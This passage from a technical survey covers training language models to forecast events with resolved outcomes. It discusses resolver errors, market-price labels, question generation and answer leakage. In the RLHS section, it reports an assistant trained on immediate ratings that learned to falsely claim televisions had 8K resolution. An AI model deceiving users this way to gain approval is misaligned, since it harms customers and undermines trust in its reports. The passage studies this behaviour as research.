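*Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al.) makes a stronger claim about its resolver: "resolution errors introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals", meaning rewards that the student's own output can shape. The part about endogenous rewards follows from the design, because the resolver never sees the student's forecasts and so no forecast can affect its own label.

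The first half is true only in a special case. Errors are pure noise only when false Yes and false No labels balance for every *X*, which requires *a*(1 − *q*) = *bq*. If *a* is 2% and *b* is 10%, they balance only where *q* is one in six. The student learns forecasts that are too high below that point and too low above it. The errors in the example of the little-covered countries are even less like noise. Keeping the resolver separate stops the student from influencing it, but the student can still learn the resolver's systematic errors.

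Turtel and colleagues discard questions the resolver is unsure about. This should remove many mistakes, but it can also bias the student, which learns the probability of a Yes among the questions that remain. One news report may be enough to confirm that an event happened, while confirming that it didn't requires a search that finds nothing. Suppose each event has a true probability of 30%, and the resolver is confident about 90% of the events that happen and 60% of those that don't. The share of Yes labels among the remaining questions is then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or 39%, so the student learns a forecast that is 9 points too high even though every remaining label is correct.

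The paper acknowledges that its automated pipeline may introduce biases or gaps in coverage, but it also contains some evidence that these did not dominate. The trained student's Brier score improved at least as much on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus as on questions from the automated pipeline. If the student had mainly learned one resolver's biases, it should have improved less on questions from elsewhere. The comparison cannot rule out errors that both sources share, such as overlooking events that the English-language press did not report.

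### What noise costs

Even perfectly accurate labels contain a lot of noise. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a true probability of 70%, and one always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. On average, the first forecaster is ahead by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question.

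The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.21, or about 0.092, which is about nine times the average advantage. It takes (2 × 0.092/0.01)², or about 340 questions, for the average advantage to equal two standard errors. Even with that many questions, there is only an even chance of seeing a gap that large. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result takes about 660 questions. The log score requires a similar number, with about 350 questions in place of the 340.

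For the Brier score, the number of questions needed is 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*², where *d* is the difference between the honest forecast and the other one. Halving *d* quadruples the number of questions. Telling 70% from 69% would take about 34,000.

Resolver errors increase the number of questions needed even when they do no lasting harm. With the constant error rates of 2% and 10%, true probabilities of 70% and 60% produce Yes labels 63.6% and 54.8% of the time. This narrows the gap from 10 points to 8.8 and makes the labels slightly more variable. A developer who knows the error rates and adjusts both forecasts for them needs about 480 questions to tell the two forecasts apart, instead of 340.

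These figures also hold only if the events are independent. If questions come in groups of ten about the same crisis, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, 340 questions carry only as much information as 62 independent ones. Asking about one event on several dates adds forecasts but no new outcomes. Ye and colleagues trained their model on 3,965 combinations of event and date from 1,028 events.

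However, a student does not have to learn each probability separately. If it learns from questions about trade talks that officials announce deals too early, it can apply this to ceasefires. The calculation gives the evidence needed to correct one particular error, but a useful lesson can draw on evidence from many kinds of question.

### Outcomes or market prices

A developer who wants less noisy labels could use prices from a prediction market, where people bet on events. A contract that pays a dollar if the event happens and trades at 65 cents implies a probability of roughly 65%. If the penalty is the squared distance between the student's report and the price, the student does best by reporting the average price for questions with the same *X*. As with outcomes, errors in the price that *X* does not predict average out, and the student learns the rest.

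*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that markets often match or beat polls on the same questions, but reports that a price is hard to interpret as a probability when traders hold different beliefs. Xu and colleagues add that thin trading, herding and traders' own mistakes can distort prices. They describe using prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias, because outcomes are authoritative but vary a lot, while prices vary less but carry the crowd's errors. Prices also change from day to day, so they provide many more targets than a single final result.

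Suppose the true probability is 70% and the market consistently prices questions of this kind at 65%. Its error is 0.05 however many prices the developer collects. The average of *n* outcomes has a standard error of √(0.21/*n*), which equals 0.05 when *n* is 84. The market is therefore a better guide than the outcomes until the developer has about 84 comparable ones. The break-even point would be 525 outcomes if the market's error were 0.02, and 21 if it were 0.10.

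Like a judge, the traders who set a price on the prediction date have not seen the outcome, though they may know far more than the student and have money at stake. If heavily traded events attract a lot of published commentary, a student with access to it may learn to find the consensus in *X* instead of weighing the evidence.

Amit Levy tried both kinds of label in an Oxford master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025). Levy first isolated the effect of noise with school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One version rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for getting close to the answer. Another used the answer as a probability, so an answer of 70 became a label of 100 with probability 70% and a label of 0 otherwise. A third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the models gave the original answer about 75%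 of the time with exact labels, 65% with random labels and 67.5% with the format reward. The model had learned nothing measurable from the random labels, and results varied considerably by chance.

Levy then trained models on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, giving them short summaries of the news. Levy scored each forecast by the log score it would earn on average if the market price were the true probability. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and the two larger ones from about −1 to −0.31 and −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. This score measures agreement with the market, so it cannot show whether a student has become more accurate than the market or has learned the market's mistakes.

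Levy's training on outcomes failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. The training used resolved questions from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold, and the models could read old versions of Wikipedia articles. Levy attributed the failure to noise in the outcomes, but the two experiments also differed in their questions and in the information available. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the training algorithm had included a rescaling step, later found to harm calibration, and that this weakens the outcome results. Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues left that step out and did improve their models with outcome labels.

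Levy's failure is consistent with Xu and colleagues' broader concern that rewarding outcomes alone may, in some set-ups, teach a model to give little more than the base rate. This didn't happen in a test in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, where a model estimated the chances that computer programs would pass some of their checks. Over twelve rounds of refitting, each with 1,920 settled claims, its estimates moved away from the base rate and became more informative. However, program checks give much cleaner results than news events, and give them immediately.

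### The case for mixed labels

Lee and colleagues argue for using both prices and outcomes as labels, relying more on prices where similar events are scarce, as with US presidential elections, and more on outcomes where such events are plentiful. They support this with a simulation in which an event passes through an intermediate stage. Their example is a SpaceX launch that people ask about in December. An early test succeeds or fails in February, and the outcome is known in March.

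Suppose the test has a 60% chance of success, and the launch has a 90% chance of success after a good test and a 40% chance after a bad one. The correct probability in December is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. If traders give the test only a 50% chance but are right about everything else, the December price is 65%. By late February they know how the test went, so the price is 90% or 40%. Over many such launches, these later prices average 70%, the correct December probability. Their variance is 0.06, compared with 0.21 for outcomes, so about 24 of them are as informative as 84 outcomes.

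A later price can therefore be a better label than either the original price or the outcome. If a later forecaster reports the correct probability given *X* and some additional evidence, the average of these reports for a given *X* is the correct probability given *X* alone. Averaging does not remove the later forecaster's predictable errors, however. In the launch example, traders who overrated SpaceX's chances after a good test would pass that error on to the student.

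Prices and outcomes can also be averaged. With 84 comparable outcomes and a constant price error of 0.05, the price and the average outcome have the same expected squared error, and weighting them equally halves it. With 840 outcomes, the price should get only about 9% of the weight. But nobody knows the price's error in advance, and measuring it requires outcomes.

Lee and colleagues suggest several ways to combine outcomes and market prices in training. One is to penalise forecasts that are far from the price, with a smaller penalty for markets that have few participants. Another is to give the student the price as an input. If the label is still the outcome, the student can then learn how much weight to give the price on each kind of question, without the market's errors becoming part of the target. But most questions that developers generate automatically from news have no market, so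 a student that depends on prices would have little information for forecasting them.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Human feedback involves a similar choice between rating advice immediately and waiting to see how it turns out. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to guess the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared immediate ratings with ratings given after a simulated outcome. In their main example, a customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the shopping assistant can see the specifications.

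A large language model played the customer and rated the assistant during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the benefit to the customer fell, because the assistant learned to make false claims. For example, it said that two of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution when none did. In a second version, the simulated customer rated the assistant only after learning whether the purchase met its needs. The assistant trained this way correctly said that no television qualified.

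The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people. Utility was −1 for a purchase that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
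| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants at first, so their immediate ratings could not tell good advice from bad.

Liang and colleagues argue that this approach works even if the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world. That model may be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting its advice. The argument resembles the claim in *Future-as-Label* and has the same limit. If the simulation consistently overrates a brand, the assistant will learn to recommend it. This problem hardly arose in the shopping experiments because the specifications were known exactly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate where consequences take a long time to unfold and have complicated causes.

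### Questions that outcomes do not settle

Many important questions never receive an outcome label because they concern the distant future, are too vague to settle, or ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Others can be labeled incorrectly because the truth never becomes public. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of carrying out a covert operation, and one in five such operations becomes public. A resolver that relies on public records will label the question Yes 10% of the time. A student trained on these labels will forecast 10%, which is the probability that the operation both happens and becomes public. Asking instead whether the press will report an operation would make the labels correct but leave the original question unanswered.

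Lee and colleagues propose labelling unresolved questions with a later forecast. Where there is no market, the forecast would come from a model that has seen more recent evidence. One of their examples is whether ChatGPT has had a positive impact on English education. A model asked years after the release can draw on studies and experience that did not exist at the time, so its answer may contain information that the student lacked. But nothing ever corrects this later model. If there is little new evidence, its answer mostly reflects its prior, and the student learns to imitate the later model's judgment.

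Simulations can label some questions about what might have happened, because a developer can copy a saved game, change one thing and run both versions. In the real world, only one course of events takes place. An early version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) introduced this technique for testing forecasters. The full study (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on rare events, conditional outcomes and the effects of interventions in three simulated worlds. The scores correlated strongly with general measures of the models' capabilities (0.86), which suggests that generally capable models are also better at such questions. The correlation does not show that training on real outcomes would make a model better at them, and a simulation's answers are only as realistic as its rules.

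What a student learns from questions with known outcomes could well carry over to questions without them. To forecast public events well, it must discount claims by interested parties, look for independent confirmation and consider how often similar things have happened. These skills would also help it judge whether a covert operation took place. The student also uses the same weights for both kinds of question, which makes it more likely that improvements in its reasoning will spread.

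Outcome training may not determine what the student does on such questions. A student that estimates what is true and one that estimates what the press will report give the same forecasts, and earn the same rewards, on questions where the press reliably reports the truth. Their forecasts differ on the covert operation, but no reward there favors either one. If some training questions are about events that often go unreported, the student that estimates what the press will report earns more reward.

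Liang and colleagues came closest to a test when they trained models only on the shopping task and then gave them standard tests of truthfulness and other behaviour. On one set of tests for false statements, the version trained on ratings given after the outcome averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings. It also did better on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. So training on one narrow task did affect honesty elsewhere. But the gains were modest, the training rewarded good advice instead of accurate probabilities, and the test questions all have known answers.

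No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on real-world outcomes and then tests it on truths that usually stay hidden. Researchers could build a test from facts that emerged late, through court cases, audits or declassified files. They would leave these cases out of training, give the student only what was public before the disclosure, and ask it what had really happened. The test would cover only secrets that eventually came out, which may differ from those that never do.

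## How questions are written and outcomes determined

Developers can produce thousands of training questions with known answers in two ways. A model can read the news up to the prediction date and write questions about what might happen next, and a resolver then answers them from later news. Or a model can turn the result reported in an article into a question.

### Writing forwards and writing backwards

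In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues freeze a collection of English-language news at the prediction date, leaving out articles with a missing or unclear publication time. A model uses this news to write a yes/no question about an event that later news should settle. Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved the questions, and the researchers dropped the uncertain cases, leaving 5,120 training questions and 500 test questions.

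A model that writes questions only from news published before the outcome can't leak the outcome from those articles, and it can ask about events that never happen. But the resolver then has to find out what happened, sometimes when no article addresses the question directly.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* draws its training set, OpenForesight, from 248,321 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One model wrote up to three questions per article, copying each answer from the text, and a second model checked them.

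| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from the articles | 744,963 |
| Judged valid | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing questions that revealed the answer | 150,500 |
| After removing numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents per question. Working backwards from reported events to questions gives the developer the answers from the start and includes surprises that nobody would have thought to ask about. However, the model writing the questions has access to the answers, so its wording or choice of question can reveal them. The method also produces questions only about events that happened and that journalists reported.

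The checks made a large difference. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unchecked questions, its forecasts got worse. After they removed revealed answers, training improved the forecasts, and 10,000 questions that had passed every check improved them more than 30,000 that had passed only that one. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, reports in its abstract that training on uncurated questions lowers performance.

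### One question from article to label

A model wrote the earlier question about Ukraine's new prime minister from a *Guardian* live blog dated 17 July 2025. It also wrote a sentence of background, saying that parliament is scheduled to vote on an appointment, and the resolution criteria. The criteria specify that the source is an official parliamentary announcement, the resolution date is 17 July and the answer must be a full name. The recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

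A second model then checks that the article supports both the question and the answer, that the question is forward-looking, and that the answer is definite and known by the publication date. It also replaces details in the text that hint at the answer with general terms. Finally, a program discards the question if the answer still appears in it. Because the article supplies the answer, no resolver has to search for the outcome. The researchers agreed with the automatic comparisons between the student's answer and the recorded one in over 95% of the cases they checked by hand.

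A model working forwards from June's news might have generated the question of whether Ukraine would replace its prime minister by 17 July. A resolver would then have had to find the vote and confirm its date. If no vote had taken place, the answer would have been No, but there would have been no report of a vote from which to write the question backwards.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate forward method. It was designed to test forecasters, but Mantic modelled its training pipeline partly on it. The researchers began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had AI agents with web search draft 14,073 questions and add precise criteria. In earlier trials without search, models had produced questions about events that were already impossible, such as whether a space mission postponed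 to 2026 would fly by the end of 2025.

Other agents then rated each question on its quality, its lack of ambiguity and how certainly an agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine. The agents that wrote the questions could not have known the outcomes, because they finished by 2 October 2025 and the events fell between then and 31 December. The questions were resolved in January 2026.

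### Wording, sources and dates

A precise question specifies an event, a deadline and a source. For example, Bosse and colleagues ask whether US Customs and Border Protection will report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. Naming the agency's report avoids arguments over how much fentanyl officers seized, but the question has no answer if the report never appears. When an expert resolved 100 of their questions by hand, three had no valid answer. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figure for the other two.

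Backward questions are more likely to have several right answers. The OpenForesight paper gives the example of asking which company invested in a certain firm in July 2025 when several did. If only one of them is recorded as the answer, a model in training gets no reward for naming another.

News can appear well after the event. Suppose a minister resigns on 27 February and newspapers report it on 3 March. A question with a 28 February deadline should resolve Yes, but a resolver that goes by publication dates will record No. If another question about the resignation has a prediction date of 1 March, the model being trained is forecasting something that has already happened.

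*Future-as-Label* sets the resolution date to the date of the earliest source that supports the outcome. For OpenForesight, the model that writes the questions proposes a resolution date, and the researchers use the earlier of that date and the article's publication date, because the result was known by the time the article came out. The resolution date can still be too late if the article reports an old event and the model fails to notice. As a precaution, the student model receives only news from at least a month before the resolution date.

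The researchers also had a model with web search look for the earliest date each test question's answer was known. On average, 70% of the original dates were within a month of the date the model found. For the other 30%, a one-month gap may not have kept the answer out of the student's news. The researchers then dropped questions whose answers were known before May 2025, when the test period began, which left only 64%. They did not repeat this search for the training questions because of the cost, so the student was probably trained to predict some outcomes that had already been reported.

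### Measured label quality

To check the training set, the OpenForesight researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model each question with its source article. The model gave the recorded answer 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the articles support the answers. This check cannot detect a wrong date or an error in the article.

The 1,000 candidate test questions went through stricter checks. A model with web search could reliably answer 85% of them without the source article. After the date check, the researchers read the remaining questions and kept 302, roughly half. They rejected questions with several right answers, plans that could still change, purely local matters and already established facts. Only some of these faults make a label wrong, but the researchers did not review the training questions this way. One of the dataset's published examples is the question of which country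 would host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. The training articles end in April 2025, so the answer, Brazil, was still only a published plan.

Bosse and colleagues measured the accuracy of a resolver that searches for outcomes. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolve each question, and a fourth, running Claude Opus 4.5, settles any disagreement. The three disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. Judged against the expert's answers to the 100 sampled questions, the system made four errors: one false Yes, one false No and two questions it should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because their calculation starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

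About 29% of the questions in the full set resolved Yes. If the sample had a similar share, it contained one false Yes among about 71 events that didn't happen, a rate of 1.4%, and one false No among about 29 that did, a rate of 3.4%. Each rate is based on a single error, so the true rates could be several times higher.

The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. That inference is safe for an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but not for an entry in a government database. Current agents also struggle with search forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDFs. Such errors depend on the subject of the question, so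 a model trained on these resolutions can learn them.

The resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions as unanswerable. If 3% of them needed annulling, as in the expert's sample, it should have annulled about 45. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. A stronger model can help. For a question about whether a US government web page would list certain road-safety grants by a deadline, Opus 4.5 either found archived copies of the page or concluded that it could not verify the answer, while Gemini 3 Pro relied on the current page and its "last updated" date.

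The resolver in *Future-as-Label* is a single, older and smaller model, so the 4.9% does not apply to it. Discarding its uncertain cases should help, but would miss any errors where it confidently takes a lack of reports as a No, which may happen. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 5,120 labels would take about 1,100 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 65 hours and would measure an error rate of around 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

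### What discarding leaves out

The effect of discarding a question depends on when the developer does it. Bosse and colleagues' agents rated questions before the events, using only what was known at the time. Filtering this way changes which questions remain, but not how often a given kind of question resolves Yes. A filter that uses later evidence can change both. For example, if a resolver settles a larger share of questions about events that happened than about events that didn't, discarding the unsettled questions raises the proportion that resolve Yes.

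Both kinds of filter favour events that leave a clear public record. Regulatory and policy actions make up 22.5% of Bosse and colleagues' questions, and court cases and investigations another 10%. In OpenForesight, people's names make up about 45% of the answers and places 20%. A model trained on such questions gets much more practice at predicting appointments, rulings and announcements than at judging whether a policy will work or whether relations between two governments will quietly improve. A strict filter would reject most questions of the latter kind.

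### What a lucky guess earns

A model with no relevant knowledge can pick the right side of a yes/no question half the time by guessing. It can do better by always leaning towards No, which was the right answer to 71% of Bosse and colleagues' questions. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, an overconfident forecast of 5% also scores better than the correct forecast of 50% whenever the answer turns out to be No.

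A blind guess among four equally likely options is right a quarter of the time. On the Forecast-Dojo events that Ye and colleagues used for testing, a forecaster that spreads its probability evenly over the options is 22.9% accurate. Lee and colleagues note that developers can turn multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions, one for each option. A race between four candidates then becomes four questions, three of which resolve No, so always answering No is right 75% of the time.

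Free-text questions usually make lucky correct answers much rarer, because the model has to come up with the answer itself. Suppose a blind guess at a name has a 2% chance of being right, and the model assigns it that probability. Under OpenForecaster's combined reward, the guess earns 1.04 if right and loses 0.0004 if wrong, or about 0.02 on average. But a free-text question can still have few possible answers. For example, one question is which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm would affect, and there are only five others.

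A blind guess at an exact number is almost never right, but marking every other number wrong gives a near miss the same score as a wild error. The OpenForesight researchers removed questions with numeric answers, which eliminated more than half of the questions remaining at that stage. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the range into intervals or having the model give a full probability distribution. If a developer instead asks whether the number will exceed some threshold, guessing succeeds at least half the time.

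Mantic's questions, as it explained in its guest post for Thinking Machines, ask whether an event will occur before a given date. Its model first describes when the event might happen, by combining several scenarios. Suppose it gives a 30% chance to a scenario in which peace talks go well and a ceasefire takes 60 days on average, and a 70% chance to one in which talks stall and it takes 600. If the waiting times in each scenario follow an exponential distribution, the chance of a ceasefire within 88 days is

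0.3 × (1 − e^(−88/60)) + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−88/600)) = 33%.

The same description gives 15% for a 30-day deadline, so forecasts for different deadlines cannot contradict each other. The reward still depends only on whether the event happened by the deadline, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as it would on any other yes/no question.

The OpenForecaster paper argues that yes/no questions give noisy training rewards because a blind guess is right half the time. It compares three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, 20,000 free-text questions from *Forbes* articles, or 10,000 of each. On free-text questions, the model's Brier-type score (higher is better) was −0.009 before training. It rose to 0.004 with yes/no training, 0.065 with the mixture and 0.086 with free-text training. On yes/no questions from Metaculus, however, only the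 two versions trained on yes/no questions improved. The final model was therefore trained on about 52,000 free-text questions and 2,000 yes/no questions, in separate batches.

This result supports using a mixture but doesn't isolate the effect of luck, because the two sets came from different sources and covered different subjects. The Manifold questions also went back five years, so the model may have reproduced some outcomes from its pretraining data instead of forecasting them.

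### Prediction markets and public databases

On prediction markets, people write the questions and the platform settles them. The 10,000 Polymarket questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) came with a creation date, a closing date, the time of resolution and the outcome, so the researchers only had to choose a prediction date for each.

Prediction markets reflect their users' interests. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, all the main platforms overrepresent US politics, while Polymarket specialises in cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus in technology, Manifold in users' personal lives and Kalshi in sport. Several markets may concern the same event, so *Forecasting with RL*, Thinking Machines' guide to training on market questions, keeps all markets on an event together in either the training or the validation set. It excludes events that were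 open on the date that separates the two sets.

Lee and colleagues also recommend public databases. They say the US economic database FRED alone holds nearly a billion time series. But many economic indicators rise and fall together, so these series contain far less independent information than the same number of unrelated series would.

### Filings, trade data and hospital notes

Three papers from 2026 apply the method of *Future-as-Label* to specialised records. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions. The constant forecast is the share of training questions that resolved Yes.

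| Record | Source of the label | Training questions | Untrained model | Constant forecast | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | A model reads later filings | 5,609 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Trade data | A formula | 4,972 | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| Hospital notes | A model reads later notes | 6,400 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.145 |

The untrained models did no better than the constant forecast, or only negligibly better. The trained models' lead over that forecast is therefore a better measure of what they learned beyond the base rate.

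US public companies must describe the risks they face in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they rarely say how likely those risks are. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn the descriptions into questions about 1,953 companies and to find the answers in each company's later filings. Filings are the right place to check one of the questions, whether DraftKings would disclose in a filing that a state ban had ended its betting operations in that state. They are less reliable for another, whether the technology company Ceva would announce a new or larger share buyback, because Ceva could do that in a press release. The answers come only from filings, and silence counts as No, so a model trained on these answers partly learns what companies choose to disclose.

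Training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.142 to 0.029. The Brier score for legal and regulatory events improved from 0.174 to 0.109, while the score for revenue and sales worsened slightly, from 0.248 to 0.253. Turtel and colleagues suggest that filings report distinct events more clearly than financial results, which are often a matter of degree. These categories contain only 41 and 68 test questions, so the comparison is tentative.

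Trade data can provide labels without a language model. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) uses a monthly index of disruption for 25 countries and 88 products. A question resolves Yes if the index rises the next month by at least one standard deviation of its past monthly changes. In October 2025 the index for furniture was 0.53 and the required rise was 0.35, so Yes required an index of at least 0.88 in November.

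Determining outcomes with a formula avoids errors from misread articles, but the dates still matter. The student receives the index for the month in which it makes its forecast. If the index is published late, as the paper says conventional indicators are, a real forecaster would not have had that figure yet. The 452 test questions cover only four months, so one bad month for shipping could affect many labels.

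*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) used notes from 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The researchers split each patient's notes at a random time before discharge. A model wrote questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or a ventilator, and answered them from the later ones. The researchers dropped questions for which the later notes supported neither answer. The Brier score improved, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.040.

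Late reporting is a problem here too. If staff put a patient on a ventilator at two o'clock, the split falls at three and a nurse records the ventilation at six, the resolver may treat it as having happened after the split. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge possible errors in labels and timing. With about ten questions per admission, the 500 test questions come from only around 50 hospital stays, so one patient's sudden decline can determine several answers.

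## Keeping later information out of the student's input

A student that can read how an event turned out can repeat the outcome instead of forecasting it. The outcome can reach the student's input through the wording of a question, the choice of which questions to keep, or the pages the student reads while researching.

### Answers in the wording

The model that wrote the OpenForesight questions saw articles containing the answers and was told not to reveal them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that over 40% of the 157,260 questions selected from those articles, or more than 60,000, still contained the exact text of the answer. The second model eliminated about 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting questions, and the final text search removed the rest. This stage removed only 6,760 questions, so rewriting saved most of the affected ones.

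A search for the answer's exact text misses descriptions of the answer. If the question about Ukraine's next prime minister had mentioned the economy minister's promotion, it would have passed the search, even though this would have identified Yulia Svyrydenko, who held that post.

These leaks may explain why training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made Qwen3-8B, the model behind OpenForecaster, worse at forecasting. The researchers suggest that the unfiltered questions may have taught the model to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. But unfiltered questions had other faults too, since 60% of the original candidates failed the validity checks. Leak removal alone also does not explain the success of the 10,000 fully filtered questions, because they had passed the validity checks as well and all came from *Forbes*.

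A question's wording can also reveal its answer without stating it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. The question comes from a set that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in that set and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. On questions with four options, it chose correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When they generated similar questions with a newer model and better instructions, its accuracy fell to 55%. On yes/no questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, the small model got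 55% and 59% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Developers could use such a model as a simple check on their own questions. If the model does much better than guessing when it hasn't read any news, the wording probably reveals something about the outcome. One partial remedy is to add slightly altered copies of each question that resolve the opposite way, but Paleka and colleagues found that the resulting questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

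### Questions that can only resolve one way

Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. A dataset of resolved questions can reveal answers in the same way. If a developer builds one in 2026, it can include "Will X happen before 2040?" only if X has already happened.

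The bias can also favor No. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. By 2025 the question had resolved No, but it could not have resolved Yes by then, because her hundredth birthday would have been in 2026.

Suppose a set of questions ask whether various events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 10% chance of happening each year. The correct forecast for each question is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After two years, 19% of the questions have resolved Yes and the rest are still open. If a developer keeps only the resolved questions, every answer in the training set is Yes. The student can then learn from the rewards alone that a distant deadline means Yes, even if it doesn't know that it is forecasting past events, and forecast nearly 100% for live questions where the correct forecast is 65%.

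At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another forecasting dataset, the share was at least 10%.

Turtel and colleagues addressed the problem in their Polymarket study by keeping only test questions that were originally due to close by the time they built the dataset. Once a question's deadline has passed, its answer is available whether it is Yes or No. Questions that resolved early can stay if their deadlines have passed. Removing them would create the opposite bias, toward No, because a question can resolve Yes as soon as the event happens but usually can't resolve No until the deadline.

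The remedy excludes long-range questions, such as the ten-year questions in the example, until their deadlines pass. Turtel and colleagues describe it as an extra step for their 1,265 test questions, not for their 10,000 training questions. Their training might therefore have rewarded a student for assuming that questions with distant deadlines resolve Yes, although their test could not have.

The choice of prediction date can reveal the outcome too. Suppose a developer always sets it between 7 and 90 days before the question resolved. If the student sees a deadline six months away, the question must have resolved early, so the answer is almost certainly Yes. The developer can avoid this by setting the date relative to the original deadline instead. If an event then turns out to have happened before the prediction date, the developer can safely drop that question, because anyone forecasting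 on that date would have known the answer.

### Searches that return the future

Google and DuckDuckGo let users limit a search to pages from before a given date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these limits on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the limit to the day each question opened and collected up to about 100 pages per question. A model that had the correct answer then checked each page for later information.

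| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed or strongly suggested the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A student that reads only five pages would encounter fewer leaks, although a search engine may well rank a page that reveals the answer near the top. Leaks were also less common for newer questions, probably because website owners had had less time to update the pages. Among Google's results, 46% of pages leaked for questions opened in 2021 and 27% for those opened in 2025.

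Pages containing later information can get past a date limit in several ways. One example question, with a limit of November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was unchanged but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The absence of an event can also reveal the answer. For a question on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the two countries' conflicts up to 2025 that included no war.

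El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer. The clean pages hardly helped, while the leaks more than halved the error. The gap would be smaller on a typical set of questions, because the researchers chose these questions for having leaked answers.

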